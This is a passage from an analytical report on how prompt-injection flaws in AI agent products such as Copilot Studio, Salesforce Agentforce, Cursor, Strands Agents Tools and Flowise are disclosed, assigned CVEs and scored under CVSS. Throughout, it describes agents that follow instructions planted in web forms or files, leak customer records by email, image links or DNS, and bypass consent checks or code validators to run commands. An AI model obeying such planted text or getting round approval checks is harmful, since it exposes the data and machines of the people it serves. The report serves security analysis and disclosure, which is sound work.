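| Can email only company addresses, with no other way to leak or alter data | No loss of confidentiality | 0.0 |

The same flaw can therefore score anywhere from None to Critical. Even these scores don't account for how much data leaks. Once the owner has rated confidentiality as High, a leak of 500 customer records gets the same score as a leak of five million.

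Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, has a simpler way to identify dangerous agents. According to VentureBeat, he looks for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the ShareLeak attack. VentureBeat recommends restricting an agent's outgoing email to the company's own domains, which is the last row of the table. This works for an agent that routes enquiries to staff, but it would prevent a customer-service agent from replying to customers.

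Some owners give agents more access than their tasks need. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of IEEE, told VentureBeat that organisations clone human users' accounts for their agents. An employee who handles enquiries may have permission to open thousands of customer records but look at only a few each day. An agent with the same permissions can retrieve them all in response to one form entry.

Copilot Studio also lets an owner have an outside security service approve or block each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. Capsule sells such a service, which uses small language models to judge the agent's intent. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, objected that analysing intent "cannot always work" and argued for monitoring what agents do. CrowdStrike sells that kind of monitoring, so both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. A fixed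 rule against emailing customer lists to unknown addresses would be more predictable than either a model's judgement or an alert after the email is sent.

These adjustments do not change the published record, and Microsoft has already fixed the flaw. They can still help an owner decide which agents' logs to check first and identify which agents would be most exposed if another researcher finds a different way to inject instructions.

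### Why a public entry point matters

A public form lets anyone send text to the agent. CVSS records this as no privileges required and no user interaction, but those values describe a single attempt, and an attacker can submit the form repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An instruction that the model follows 5 per cent of the time would have a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 60.

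These numbers are hypothetical, and real attempts may not be independent. A filter that blocks one entry will probably block an identical one, and an owner may notice dozens of strange comments. But an attacker can vary the wording and spread the entries over several weeks. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attempts is therefore much weaker on an open form than against an attacker who has only one chance.

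Submitting the form triggered the agent, so ShareLeak also required no waiting, unlike EchoLeak, and no persuasion, unlike SearchLeak. The attacker chose when the attack happened and could check an inbox to see whether it had worked.

CISA's assessment reflects this better than the CVSS score does. On 24 January, CISA added an SSVC entry to the CVE Program's record that rated ShareLeak as automatable, with total technical impact. It had given EchoLeak the same two ratings, although Microsoft's base scores for the flaws differ by 1.8 points. CVE-2026-24307, the Copilot flaw published on the same day as ShareLeak, has a higher CVSS score of 9.3, but CISA rated it as not automatable. Ranking these two flaws by score alone would put ShareLeak second, even though it is the one attackers could exploit at scale.

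CISA's definition of "total" covers complete disclosure of a system's information as well as complete control of the software. CISA could therefore have chosen that rating because of the leak alone, so it doesn't settle the argument over integrity. "Automatable" also doesn't measure how many targets there are. A script can submit entries to thousands of forms, but only some of those forms will feed an agent, and only some of those agents will have valuable data and a way to send it out.

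That last number would matter most for judging the overall risk, but the available figures are only loosely related to it. Capsule's announcement cites a Microsoft report that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, a category that includes Copilot Studio. The figure counts companies whether their agents answer strangers on a public website or summarise meetings for their own staff. It doesn't measure how many Copilot Studio agents accept public input, or how many could have leaked customer data through ShareLeak.

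Microsoft is in the best position to count them, because the agents run on its servers and it can see which triggers and connections each one uses. It could have put the count in the advisory without identifying anyone, and customers would have known whether the flaw threatened a few unusual agents or a common design. The count would not have changed ShareLeak's base score, since CVSS doesn't factor in the number of customers affected.

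## PipeLeak and ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce: similar flaws without a CVE

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores companies' records of customers and leads (potential customers). Its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. Two security companies showed that a stranger could extract lead data from Agentforce by filling in a public form, much as in ShareLeak. Noma Security published ForcedLeak in September 2025, and Capsule Security published PipeLeak in April 2026, on the same day as ShareLeak. Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE identifier and a severity score, but Salesforce gave neither to ForcedLeak or PipeLeak.

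### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the trusted list

Both attacks begin with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves each entry as a lead. Typical users include conference attendees, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that one field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for an attacker's instructions. The planted text takes effect only when an employee asks Agentforce about that lead.

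According to Willison, the text in *ForcedLeak* contained instructions for the agent to look up the leads' email addresses and end its answer with an image whose web address included them. Displaying the answer would send the data to whoever ran the image's server, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce's content security policy was meant to block images from unknown sites, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain and received the data.

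Salesforce first corrected the policy. On 8 September 2025, 42 days after Noma reported the flaw, it also began blocking agents from using any outside web address that an administrator had not approved, through a feature it calls Trusted URLs. The 42 days are counted from the dates in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025).

The expired domain was an ordinary mistake in a list that Salesforce maintained, and no customer had chosen it. Salesforce could correct it without making the model better at resisting instructions. The case for assigning a CVE identifier is therefore stronger for ForcedLeak than for a prompt injection that depends on the model alone.

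### PipeLeak: the agent's own email action

Trusted URLs did not stop PipeLeak because the data left by email. The attacker again planted instructions in a lead form, and an employee triggered the attack by asking the agent to review the lead. In Capsule's demonstration, which CSO Online reported, the agent called the GetLeadsInformation function and emailed the results to an outside address. It had permission to do both. The employee saw no sign that data had left.

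One form entry could extract many lead records. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team "did not get to any limitation" and that the agent would go on to leak "all the CRM". There may still be a limit that the team didn't reach, and the published demonstration involved leads, not the whole CRM. Whether an attacker could also reach contracts or support cases would depend on which other functions the agent's owner had connected.

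Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve an action first. After VentureBeat's article appeared, Claw Times reported, crediting VentureBeat, that a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that email actions now required confirmation by default. Claw Times was wrong about Microsoft's patch, but Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also describes PipeLeak as patched. The phrase "specific scenario" leaves open whether the fix covers other forms or actions.

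### Human confirmation as a remedy

Salesforce was already using confirmation against prompt injection eight months earlier. Its *Security Advisories* lists two changes from August 2025 that made confirmation the default for ten Agentforce actions, including resetting a password, cancelling an order and updating a customer's contact details. None of the ten sends email. Salesforce said it was extending this to all standard actions, and it advised customers to require confirmation for sensitive custom actions. If Capsule's agent used a custom email action, "configuration-specific" may refer to that advice.

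Paz objected to the remedy, telling VentureBeat that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent" but "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". He has a point about agents that run unattended. The agent in the ShareLeak case started work whenever somebody submitted a form, so a confirmation step would have required assigning someone to approve its actions.

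But Salesforce lets an owner require confirmation for some actions and not others. An agent can read and summarise leads freely and ask for approval only before it emails an outside address. In PipeLeak, the employee had just asked about a lead and was still at the screen, where a request to approve an email to a stranger would have looked odd. VentureBeat recommended this narrower use of confirmation as an interim measure.

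The protection from confirmation still depends on what the employee sees and how carefully they read it. Someone who approves 50 legitimate emails a day may approve the 51st without checking the recipient. Confirmation also fails if the agent is chatting with the attacker and asks them to confirm. It did not address ForcedLeak's route, in which the data left through an image and the agent took no action that anyone could have approved.

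In September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, the third way researchers had found in a year to steal data by submitting instructions through the same kind of form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as a set of weaknesses that exposed CRM data through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. An attacker can hide stolen data in the name that a computer looks up. The instructions again came in through Web-to-Lead, and the attack could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). Salesforce fixed these weaknesses too.

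### Whether either flaw has received an identifier since

In September 2025, BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* called ForcedLeak "CVE-pending". No identifier appears to have followed. Salesforce's advisory list has no entry for ForcedLeak either, although the list runs to 2 October 2025, a week after Noma's publication. Salesforce did announce the Trusted URLs change to customers before the flaw became public.

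VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that PipeLeak had no advisory or CVE identifier. Salesforce is the CNA for its own products, and as of mid-October it had published no CVE records in the previous 180 days, a period that began three days after PipeLeak became public. Another CNA could have assigned an identifier, but none seems to have done so. Because Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection, the August rules might let Capsule ask a CNA of last resort for one.

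Salesforce does assign CVE identifiers to some prompt-injection flaws. In November 2025 it assigned CVE-2025-64321 to a prompt injection in the Agentforce Vibes Extension, which customers install and update themselves (GCVE, 2025). It assigned a second identifier for the same extension that month and labelled both CWE-1427.

Flaws in hosted services can also receive CVE identifiers. In January 2026, Salesforce assigned several to Marketing Cloud Engagement, its hosted marketing product. One of those flaws involved an encryption key that every customer's account shared, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4542* (2026), so only Salesforce could have replaced it. The Agentforce flaws differ from these cases because the vendor of a hosted agent platform can both fix a prompt injection by itself and attribute part of it to how a customer set up the agent.

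### What the missing identifier changes

The lack of a CVE makes very little difference to vulnerability scanners, because Agentforce has no installed version to check and tools that filter out hosted services would hide a correctly tagged CVE record anyway.

The missing CVE has a larger effect on other security tools and advisories, because people need some way to refer to the flaw. Eventus Security's *Salesforce Agentforce Flaw Enables Unrestricted Data Access* describes the attack on Agentforce's lead form under the wrong identifier, ShareLeak's CVE-2026-21520, and gives Microsoft's score of 7.5. A reader who looked up that identifier would find a Microsoft record from January and might conclude that the Agentforce flaw had been harmless since then, or that it didn't affect companies without Copilot Studio.

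Customers reviewing past activity also need dates. Noma's account gave some for ForcedLeak, but neither VentureBeat nor Claw Times gives the date Salesforce fixed PipeLeak. A CVE identifier doesn't guarantee this information, since Microsoft's record for ShareLeak has no dates for the affected service. By contrast, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22586* (2026), one of Salesforce's Marketing Cloud records, lists the product as affected before 21 January 2026. A similar entry for PipeLeak would have given customers an end date for the period they needed to review.

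The start of the period is harder to determine. An attacker could have submitted a form in July, and the instructions would have stayed in the CRM until an employee asked about that lead weeks later. Blocking one route for sending data out doesn't delete the instructions, so an agent could still read them after the fix. BeyondMachines therefore advised customers to audit their existing leads.

Companies often send suppliers a security questionnaire before buying software. If a buyer asked for all CVEs in a supplier's AI products since the start of 2025, Salesforce could truthfully leave out ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed, while Microsoft would have to list EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ShareLeak. The buyer would do better to ask for every flaw that an outsider reported and the supplier fixed, with or without a CVE, and for the dates when customers were exposed.

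Counts of CVEs per vendor have the same defect. SalesBleed was published during the 180 days in which GCVE counted no Salesforce records. Ranking agent platforms by CVE count for that period would have placed Salesforce ahead of Microsoft, but this would have reflected how the companies assign CVEs far more than how safe their agents are.

If Salesforce had assigned a CVE identifier to either flaw, it would probably have published the record without a severity score. *What is the Salesforce CNA?*, a profile by RadicalNotion.AI, reports that Salesforce has published 44 records since 2019 and that 2.3 per cent of them, or one record, include a CVSS score. CISA supplied the 9.8 score for CVE-2026-22586. NVD's *CVE-2026-22583 Detail* (2026), which covers another flaw in the same product, shows no CVSS 4.0 assessment from NIST.

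### Nothing to install, but something to do

The usual argument against CVE identifiers for hosted services is that customers can't act on them. When the vendor has already fixed every copy of the software, an alert about the flaw can distract a security team from alerts that require work. Staff from Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft discussed the question at a 2025 conference, and Conference Intel's *No Action Required* summarises the session.

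ForcedLeak fits that description poorly, because Salesforce's fix required work from administrators. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that they had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the approved list or risk a disruption. They could also make the list too permissive. PromptArmor, an AI security company, advises against wildcard entries that admit sites where anyone can post content, and recommends turning off images from domains that don't need to supply them. It also suggests masking, which replaces sensitive data with a placeholder before the model receives it.

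Customers could also investigate. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) recommended checking records of agent runs and looking for suspicious leads. A form entry thousands of characters long would be a good place to start. For PipeLeak, the log of outgoing email would be more useful, since the agent had to send the data somewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros, discussing Zenity's similar attack on a Copilot Studio agent, compared finding such a leak in the logs to finding a needle in a haystack, but knowing the technique and the dates would narrow the search considerably.

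Salesforce's argument about configuration is stronger for PipeLeak. The owner had given the agent an email action and left confirmation off, and the leak required both that action and access to other leads. Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure. Salesforce later decided to turn confirmation on by default, which supports Capsule, since there would have been little reason to change an adequate default. The CVE rules' provision on exploitable defaults also supports Capsule.

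Salesforce has accepted that reasoning before. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported more than 20 risks in OmniStudio, a Salesforce toolkit for building business applications. Salesforce assigned five CVE identifiers and declined sixteen as misconfigurations, according to BeyondMachines. One of the five, CVE-2025-43697, covered a component that did not, by default, enforce restrictions on who could read particular fields. Salesforce addressed it by adding a setting that customers had to configure. Costello agreed with Salesforce about the other sixteen, telling SC UK that they were the customers' responsibility. Salesforce and PipeLeak's finder did not agree about that flaw, but the old email default looks more like CVE-2025-43697 than like the sixteen misconfigurations.

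### Checking Noma's 9.4

Salesforce published no score for ForcedLeak, so the only one available was Noma's 9.4. The Hacker News (2025) and ThaiCERT, a government response team, both repeated it without qualification. Noma had first rated the flaw 9.1 and later increased the score, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma had recently raised $100 million for a platform that secures AI agents, as SecurityWeek noted, so it stood to benefit commercially from reporting a Critical flaw in a well-known product.

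A commercial interest doesn't make the score wrong, but the arithmetic raises a doubt. Under CVSS 3.1, only one pattern of answers yields 9.4. The attack must have the highest possible exploitability with Scope Unchanged, and the three impacts must be two Highs and a Low in some order:

```
ISS        = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.78) = 0.849
Impact     = 6.42 × 0.849 = 5.451
Base score = 5.451 + 3.887 = 9.338, rounded up to 9.4
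```

Every version of that pattern includes some loss of availability, but the accounts of ForcedLeak don't suggest that Salesforce stopped working for anyone. Replacing the Low rating with None gives 9.1, Noma's original score, but this still requires a second High impact besides the leak. Noma may have used CVSS 4.0, which can reach 9.4 with other combinations of ratings.

The table shows the CVSS 3.1 scores for attacks like ForcedLeak and PipeLeak, which have low complexity, require no account and cause a high loss of confidentiality. The low loss of integrity reflects the email that the agent in PipeLeak sent without its owner's approval.

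| | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request counts as user interaction | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with a low loss of integrity | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Employee's request doesn't count | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with a low loss of integrity | 8.2 | 9.3 |

FIRST's guidance on stored cross-site scripting favours the first two rows of the table, since an employee has to ask about the lead. With Scope Changed, for the same reasons as in ShareLeak, ForcedLeak would score 7.4 and PipeLeak 8.2, both High. Capsule called PipeLeak "critical", a rating that requires the values in the bottom right-hand cell. A confirmation step added by Salesforce would not lower the CVSS 3.1 score of an attack that already counts as needing a user, because the User Interaction metric has only one value for any amount of user involvement.

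A vendor's score needs the same scrutiny, because the vendor's reputation depends on it. Vendors don't always give the lower score, though. Microsoft scored ShareLeak low but scored EchoLeak higher than the NVD did. Microsoft also published its vectors, so outsiders can dispute each metric separately. To do the same for ForcedLeak, a customer would need to ask Noma which version of CVSS it used and what it thought the flaw made unavailable.

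## Coding agents and workflow builders: when injected text runs code

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and Agentforce gave outsiders access to data. Coding agents can also edit files and run commands, so a planted instruction can give an attacker control of a developer's computer. Workflow builders, which let people assemble agents from ready-made parts, can expose the server they run on in the same way. Four such flaws from 2025 and 2026 have CVE identifiers and published severity scores of at least 7.8. The scores depend heavily on whether an attack through a hostile file counts as a network attack, and whether a developer who starts an agent counts as taking part in the attack.

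### How text becomes a command

A language model only produces text, and the software around it carries out the actions specified in that text, such as writing a file or running a command. If the model follows a planted instruction, the damage depends on what that software allows. The software might require a person's approval for dangerous actions, inspect code before running it, or confine the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. In each of the four cases, at least one such control was missing or failed.

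CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, an attacker could hide instructions in source code that led Copilot to change a project's settings file without the developer's approval. An editor's settings can determine which programs it starts and when it asks permission, so an attacker who can change them may be able to run commands.

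Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, did ask for approval in some cases. One of its settings files lists outside tools that the agent can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains that the agent needed approval to edit an existing file of this type but not to create a new one. In CVE-2025-54135, an injected instruction could therefore create the file and use it to run the attacker's command. Abu (2025), writing for the company that found the flaw, says instead in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that the attack silently rewrites the file. If so, developers who already had the file were also exposed, contrary to what the CVE record implies.

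Amazon's Strands Agents Tools includes a tool that requests the operator's approval before running Python code. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) describes how a second tool, which calls several others at once, could pass along the setting that turns off this check. The model controlled what was passed along, so a crafted prompt could get it to disable the check.

Flowise is an open-source workflow builder. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a table by having a model write Python code, which Flowise runs on the server. A validator first checks the code against a list of forbidden patterns. In CVE-2026-70477, an attacker's message could make the model write code that passed the validator and ran without a sandbox. The attacker didn't need to log in. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* reports that the address for sending messages to Flowise agents is public by default.

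### Why a file from the internet can count as local

Microsoft's record for the Copilot flaw, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), has "remote" in its title, but according to its description, an attacker can "execute code locally". Both can be true because the attacker may be far away while the hostile text takes effect on the developer's machine. Microsoft rated the attack vector as Local, with user interaction required and a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

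Changing the first two answers produces the following scores. Complexity is Low, the attacker needs no privileges and Scope is Unchanged throughout.

```
Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

Local, user interaction required
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835
Base score     = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8

Network, user interaction required
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835
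Base score     = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, rounded up to 8.8

Network, no user interaction
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
Base score     = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, rounded up to 9.8
```

Microsoft's Local rating follows a rule in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS 3.1. If a user has to download or receive malicious content that could also have arrived on a USB drive, the scorer should choose Local. In the guide's example, a flaw in a program that opens documents is Local even if the victim got the document from a website, because the program doesn't need the network to be vulnerable. An NVD analyst applied the same reasoning to CVE-2024-45335, choosing Local over Adjacent because the vulnerable component parsed the file locally.

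The rule has long had critics. The security company Tripwire noted that scorers using CVSS 2 treated such attacks as coming over the network. Flashpoint, another security company, objected that the newer rule ignores cases where the victim only follows a link and the file may open automatically. The attack vector metric is meant to reflect how many people could launch an attack, according to FIRST, and anyone on the internet can publish a malicious document.

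The rule also lowers the score twice for much the same reason. Someone has to open the file, so the scorer sets user interaction to Required, and this dependence on another person is also part of the definition of the Local attack vector. Together, they reduce exploitability by more than half, from 3.887 to 1.835.

### When the agent fetches the text itself

The Local rating fits when a developer downloads a hostile repository and then asks an agent to work on it. The download program receives the files, and the agent later reads them from disk. Under FIRST's guide, an attack is Local if one component receives malicious data over the network and passes it to a separate, vulnerable component.

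But agents can also open web pages, read issues and check messages while they work. The developer might ask for a bug fix and never see the page that contained the instruction. Nobody has to download anything for the attacker, so the USB comparison no longer applies. Under FIRST's guide, a flaw is scored as Network when the vulnerable functionality is part of the component that receives the data, as in a web browser. An agent that fetches content itself is more like the browser than the document program.

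Deciding what counts as one component is difficult. Many agents fetch content through separate programs, including tools connected through MCP. On a strict reading, the fetching program receives the data and passes it to the vulnerable agent, which would make the attack Local. The vendor could then lower the score from 8.8 to 7.8 by moving the fetching function into a separate process, without making the attack harder. It makes more sense to treat the agent and the tools it controls as one component for this purpose.

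FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the same rules, so switching to the newer version doesn't settle the question. Under both guides, scorers should also choose Network if the attack needs a network connection to succeed. Most coding agents send their prompts to a model on a remote server, so read literally, this rule could cover nearly every attack on them. However, FIRST's example is a program that sends stolen data to an attacker's server, and a connection to the vendor's model doesn't help the attacker reach the target.

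Rating the Copilot flaw's attack vector as Local is reasonable if attackers could exploit it only through files already in the project, as Wiz describes. If Copilot could also have fetched the attacker's text during a task, the base score should have reflected that worse case. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20250813101* (2025) lists "remote access" as the way to exploit the flaw but doesn't explain how the attacker's text reaches Copilot.

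### Whether starting an agent counts as user interaction

FIRST defines user interaction in CVSS 3.1 as participation by a separate user or a "user-initiated process". An agent working on a developer's request is a process that a user initiated, so the wording supports a rating of Required. Read too broadly, however, the definition would cover every attack on a web server, because an administrator started the server. A more useful test is whether the attacker must wait for someone to act after planting the text.

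| How the hostile text reaches the agent | Attack vector | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer downloads a repository and asks the agent to work on it | Local | Required | 7.8 |
| An agent on a fixed schedule reads a hostile file already on the disk | Local | None | 8.4 |
| A developer gives the agent a task, during which it fetches a hostile page | Network | Required | 8.8 |
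| The attacker's own message or issue starts the agent | Network | None | 9.8 |

Flowise belongs in the last row, as does the nnU-Net workflow, which any GitHub user could trigger. CISA's ratings are consistent with this distinction, since it judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the Flowise flaw but not of the Copilot and Cursor flaws.

In CVSS 4.0, the Passive value for user interaction is a better fit for a developer who makes a routine request. One of FIRST's examples of Passive interaction is running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the system. Asking an agent to work on a project that contains planted text is similar. Active interaction would fit an attack that required the developer to dismiss a security warning first.

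Amazon rated user interaction differently for two very similar flaws in August 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) covers a Strands tool that runs operating-system commands. As with the Python tool, the model could turn off its approval prompt. Lutra Security's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) lists Amazon's user interaction rating as Active and the score as 7.5. For the Python tool 22 days later, Amazon chose None, and Lutra Security's *Consent bypass in python_repl tool via batch kwargs forwarding* (2026) lists a score of 9.2. The two vectors are otherwise identical.

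The choice of Active is hard to defend, because the attack bypassed the only step that required deliberate action by the operator. Somebody may still have had to give the agent a task, but that would be Passive and applies to both flaws. With Passive, both would score 7.7. If the agent answers messages from strangers, None is correct for both, and since Strands is a library, FIRST's guidance is to assume the reasonable worst case. Developers should then rescore the flaw for their own products. CVE-2026-78379 would score 0 in a product that doesn't give its agent both of the tools involved.

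### Disagreements over Cursor and Flowise

GitHub assigned the identifier for the Cursor flaw and chose a network vector with no user interaction. It also chose High complexity, Low privileges and a Changed Scope, and gave the score as 8.6. The equations produce a slightly lower result:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.777
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048
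Base score     = 1.08 × (6.048 + 1.777) = 8.451, rounded up to 8.5
```

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists 8.5, while Abu and SecurityWeek repeat the 8.6. The error doesn't change the severity band here because both scores are High, but the same 0.1 increase would move a flaw scored 8.9 into the Critical band.

The choice of metrics matters more. GitHub may have rated complexity as High because the attack needed a project without an existing settings file, but FIRST tells scorers to assume any configuration the attack requires. The Low privileges rating is also doubtful, since the attacker doesn't need an account on the developer's computer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) uses Low complexity, no privileges and an Unchanged Scope, for a score of 9.8. That vector leaves out user interaction, although the developer has to be using Cursor for the attack to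 work. Including it gives 8.8, which seems the most reasonable score if the agent fetched the hostile text itself.

The Flowise flaw has at least three scores. News coverage gave 9.8, which BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) attributes to Zero Day Initiative, the bug-buying programme that reported the flaw. The official record, the CVE Program's *Flowise* (2026), gives 9.5 under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists 9.0 under CVSS 3.1. All three scores are based on an attack over the network that requires no privileges or user interaction.

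The 9.8 score is based on Low attack complexity, whereas the other two are based on High. CVSS 4.0 defines High complexity as having to get around a security measure, and defeating Flowise's validator fits that definition. But once an attacker has found wording that works, other attackers can probably reuse it on other Flowise servers, and the High rating doesn't reflect that. All three scores are Critical, so the difference is unlikely to change an administrator's patching deadline.

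The NVD did not help settle such disagreements, because NVD's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026) showed no assessment from NIST when the Strands and Flowise records came out. The Strands flaw's severity band depends on the CVSS version. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-78379* lists 8.1 (High) under CVSS 3.1, while Amazon's score is 9.2 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0.

The Copilot flaw's temporal score is arguably out of date. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists it as 6.8, with exploit code rated "unproven". The day after Microsoft published the record, the CVE Program added a link to a researcher's public account of the attack. Counting that account as a proof of concept would raise the score to 7.0 and move it from Medium to High. Microsoft updated its part of the record in February 2026 but did not change the exploit code rating.

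### Consent checks as a security boundary

An approval prompt makes it easier to decide whether a prompt injection is a vulnerability, because it sets an explicit policy that the agent may not take a certain action unless a person agrees. If injected text gets the agent to take that action without approval, the injection has violated the policy, so nobody has to decide how well a model ought to resist hostile instructions.

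The check has to operate outside the model for this to work. Strands asked the operator for approval, but it let the model control whether to ask. In version 0.8.5, the Python tool reads the approval setting only from an environment variable that the operator sets before the agent starts. A successful injection can still make the model request dangerous code, but the model can no longer prevent the operator from refusing it.

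The check also has to cover every action with the same effect. Cursor protected existing settings files but not new ones, although both could lead to a command running. Requiring approval only for commands would leave the same gap if the agent could freely edit a file that determines which commands run.

A vendor has less reason to accept a report if the user approved the harmful action at a consent prompt. The vendor can argue that the check worked and the user made a mistake. A researcher could reply that the consent prompt was defective because it hid or misdescribed the action. An operator who deliberately turns approval off has an even weaker claim, because the CVE rules exclude the results of well-documented changes to the defaults. The Strands environment variable allows this change. An injection could then run code on the operator's machine without any flaw in the library.

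It is less clear whether bypassing a consent check changes Scope, but Unchanged is the better answer for an agent that runs with the developer's own permissions. Under FIRST's guide, Scope does not change when the application already has a valid path to the resource, and a coding agent has one because it can run commands once the user agrees. The case for Changed is that the check resembles a security authority, since it controls what the agent may do to the computer. Changed should apply when an attack escapes a real sandbox. The choice of Scope can affect the score as much as the attack vector does. With Scope Changed, the Copilot flaw would score 8.6 as a local attack and 9.6 as a network attack.

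### Why these flaws get identifiers more easily

Customers can update all four products. The fixes are in Visual Studio 17.14.12, Cursor 1.3.9, Strands Agents Tools 0.8.5 and Flowise 3.1.3. Unlike with ForcedLeak and PipeLeak, administrators can therefore install a fixed version, and scanners can check version numbers to find vulnerable installations.

CNAs also have decades of experience with flaws that let attackers run code, and the records for Copilot, Cursor and Flowise use long-established labels for command or code injection. A data leak from an assistant is harder to classify, because the assistant had permission to read the data and the vendor may blame the customer's configuration. The Kiro Web flaw, which also let an attacker run commands, received an identifier even though customers had no version to install, so the type of harm may matter on its own.

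These four cases all have CVE identifiers, so they can't show how often such flaws receive one. Vendors have closed some reports about coding agents without a CVE, but they don't always assign the identifiers themselves. GitHub assigned them for both Cursor and Flowise.

The Flowise and Copilot records have incomplete lists of affected software. The Flowise record's description gives 3.1.3 as the fixed version, but its affected-versions field covers only versions before 3.1.2. A scanner that relied on that field would treat 3.1.2 as safe. GitLab's entry correctly covers all versions before 3.1.3. The Copilot record lists only Visual Studio 2022, but the settings file in Wiz's account belongs to Visual Studio Code, a separate Microsoft editor.

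### Naming the injection or the missing sandbox

The records differ on which part of such an attack is the flaw. In April 2026, GitHub published CVE-2026-41264 for an earlier flaw in Flowise's CSV Agent. The record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Flowise* (2026), attributes the flaw to a lack of proper sandboxing for code that the model writes. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw but attributes it to insufficient sanitisation of the text that goes into the prompt.

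Those explanations suggest different fixes. Sanitising the prompt requires recognising hostile instructions in ordinary language, which no filter does reliably. A sandbox limits what the code can do regardless of why the model wrote it, so it would also limit the damage from harmful code the model wrote by mistake. The flaw is therefore better described as the missing sandbox, and prompt injection as the way to reach it.

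Cursor's advisory makes this distinction. SecurityWeek quotes it as describing an attack "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability", which makes the missing approval Cursor's own defect. FIRST's guidance on chained vulnerabilities lets a scorer combine the easiest way in with the most serious result. In its example, a remote attack that needs a user's help leads to a local flaw that gives full control, and the combined vector scores 8.8. This matches the network version of the Copilot vector. Scoring the missing approval alone would understate what an outsider could do with it.

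Leaving prompt injection out of the record causes a different problem. Microsoft's description of the Copilot flaw mentions only command injection, so readers wouldn't learn that the danger was opening an untrusted project. Developers who couldn't yet update needed to know that more than the name of the weakness.

The Strands records show that flaws with the same cause can get very different labels. Callahan's *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days* (2026) traces four flaws from July and August to settings that the model could control but only the operator should have. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) uses "incorrect authorisation" for one of them, which let the model redirect web requests that carried credentials. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) uses "insecure direct object reference" for another, which let the model choose the value that kept customers' stored memories apart.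 The title of the command tool's record includes "prompt injection", so a search for any one of these terms would miss most of the group.

### Fixes that leave other routes open

Callahan's article came out before CVE-2026-78379, a fifth flaw with the same cause. Amazon had already removed the model's control over the command tool's approval prompt on 3 August. The Python tool had a similar prompt, but the model could still reach its setting indirectly, through the tool that calls other tools. Checking only the settings that each tool openly offers the model would have missed this route. Cursor had a second flaw in how it handled MCP tools, CVE-2025-54136. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* covers both Cursor flaws.

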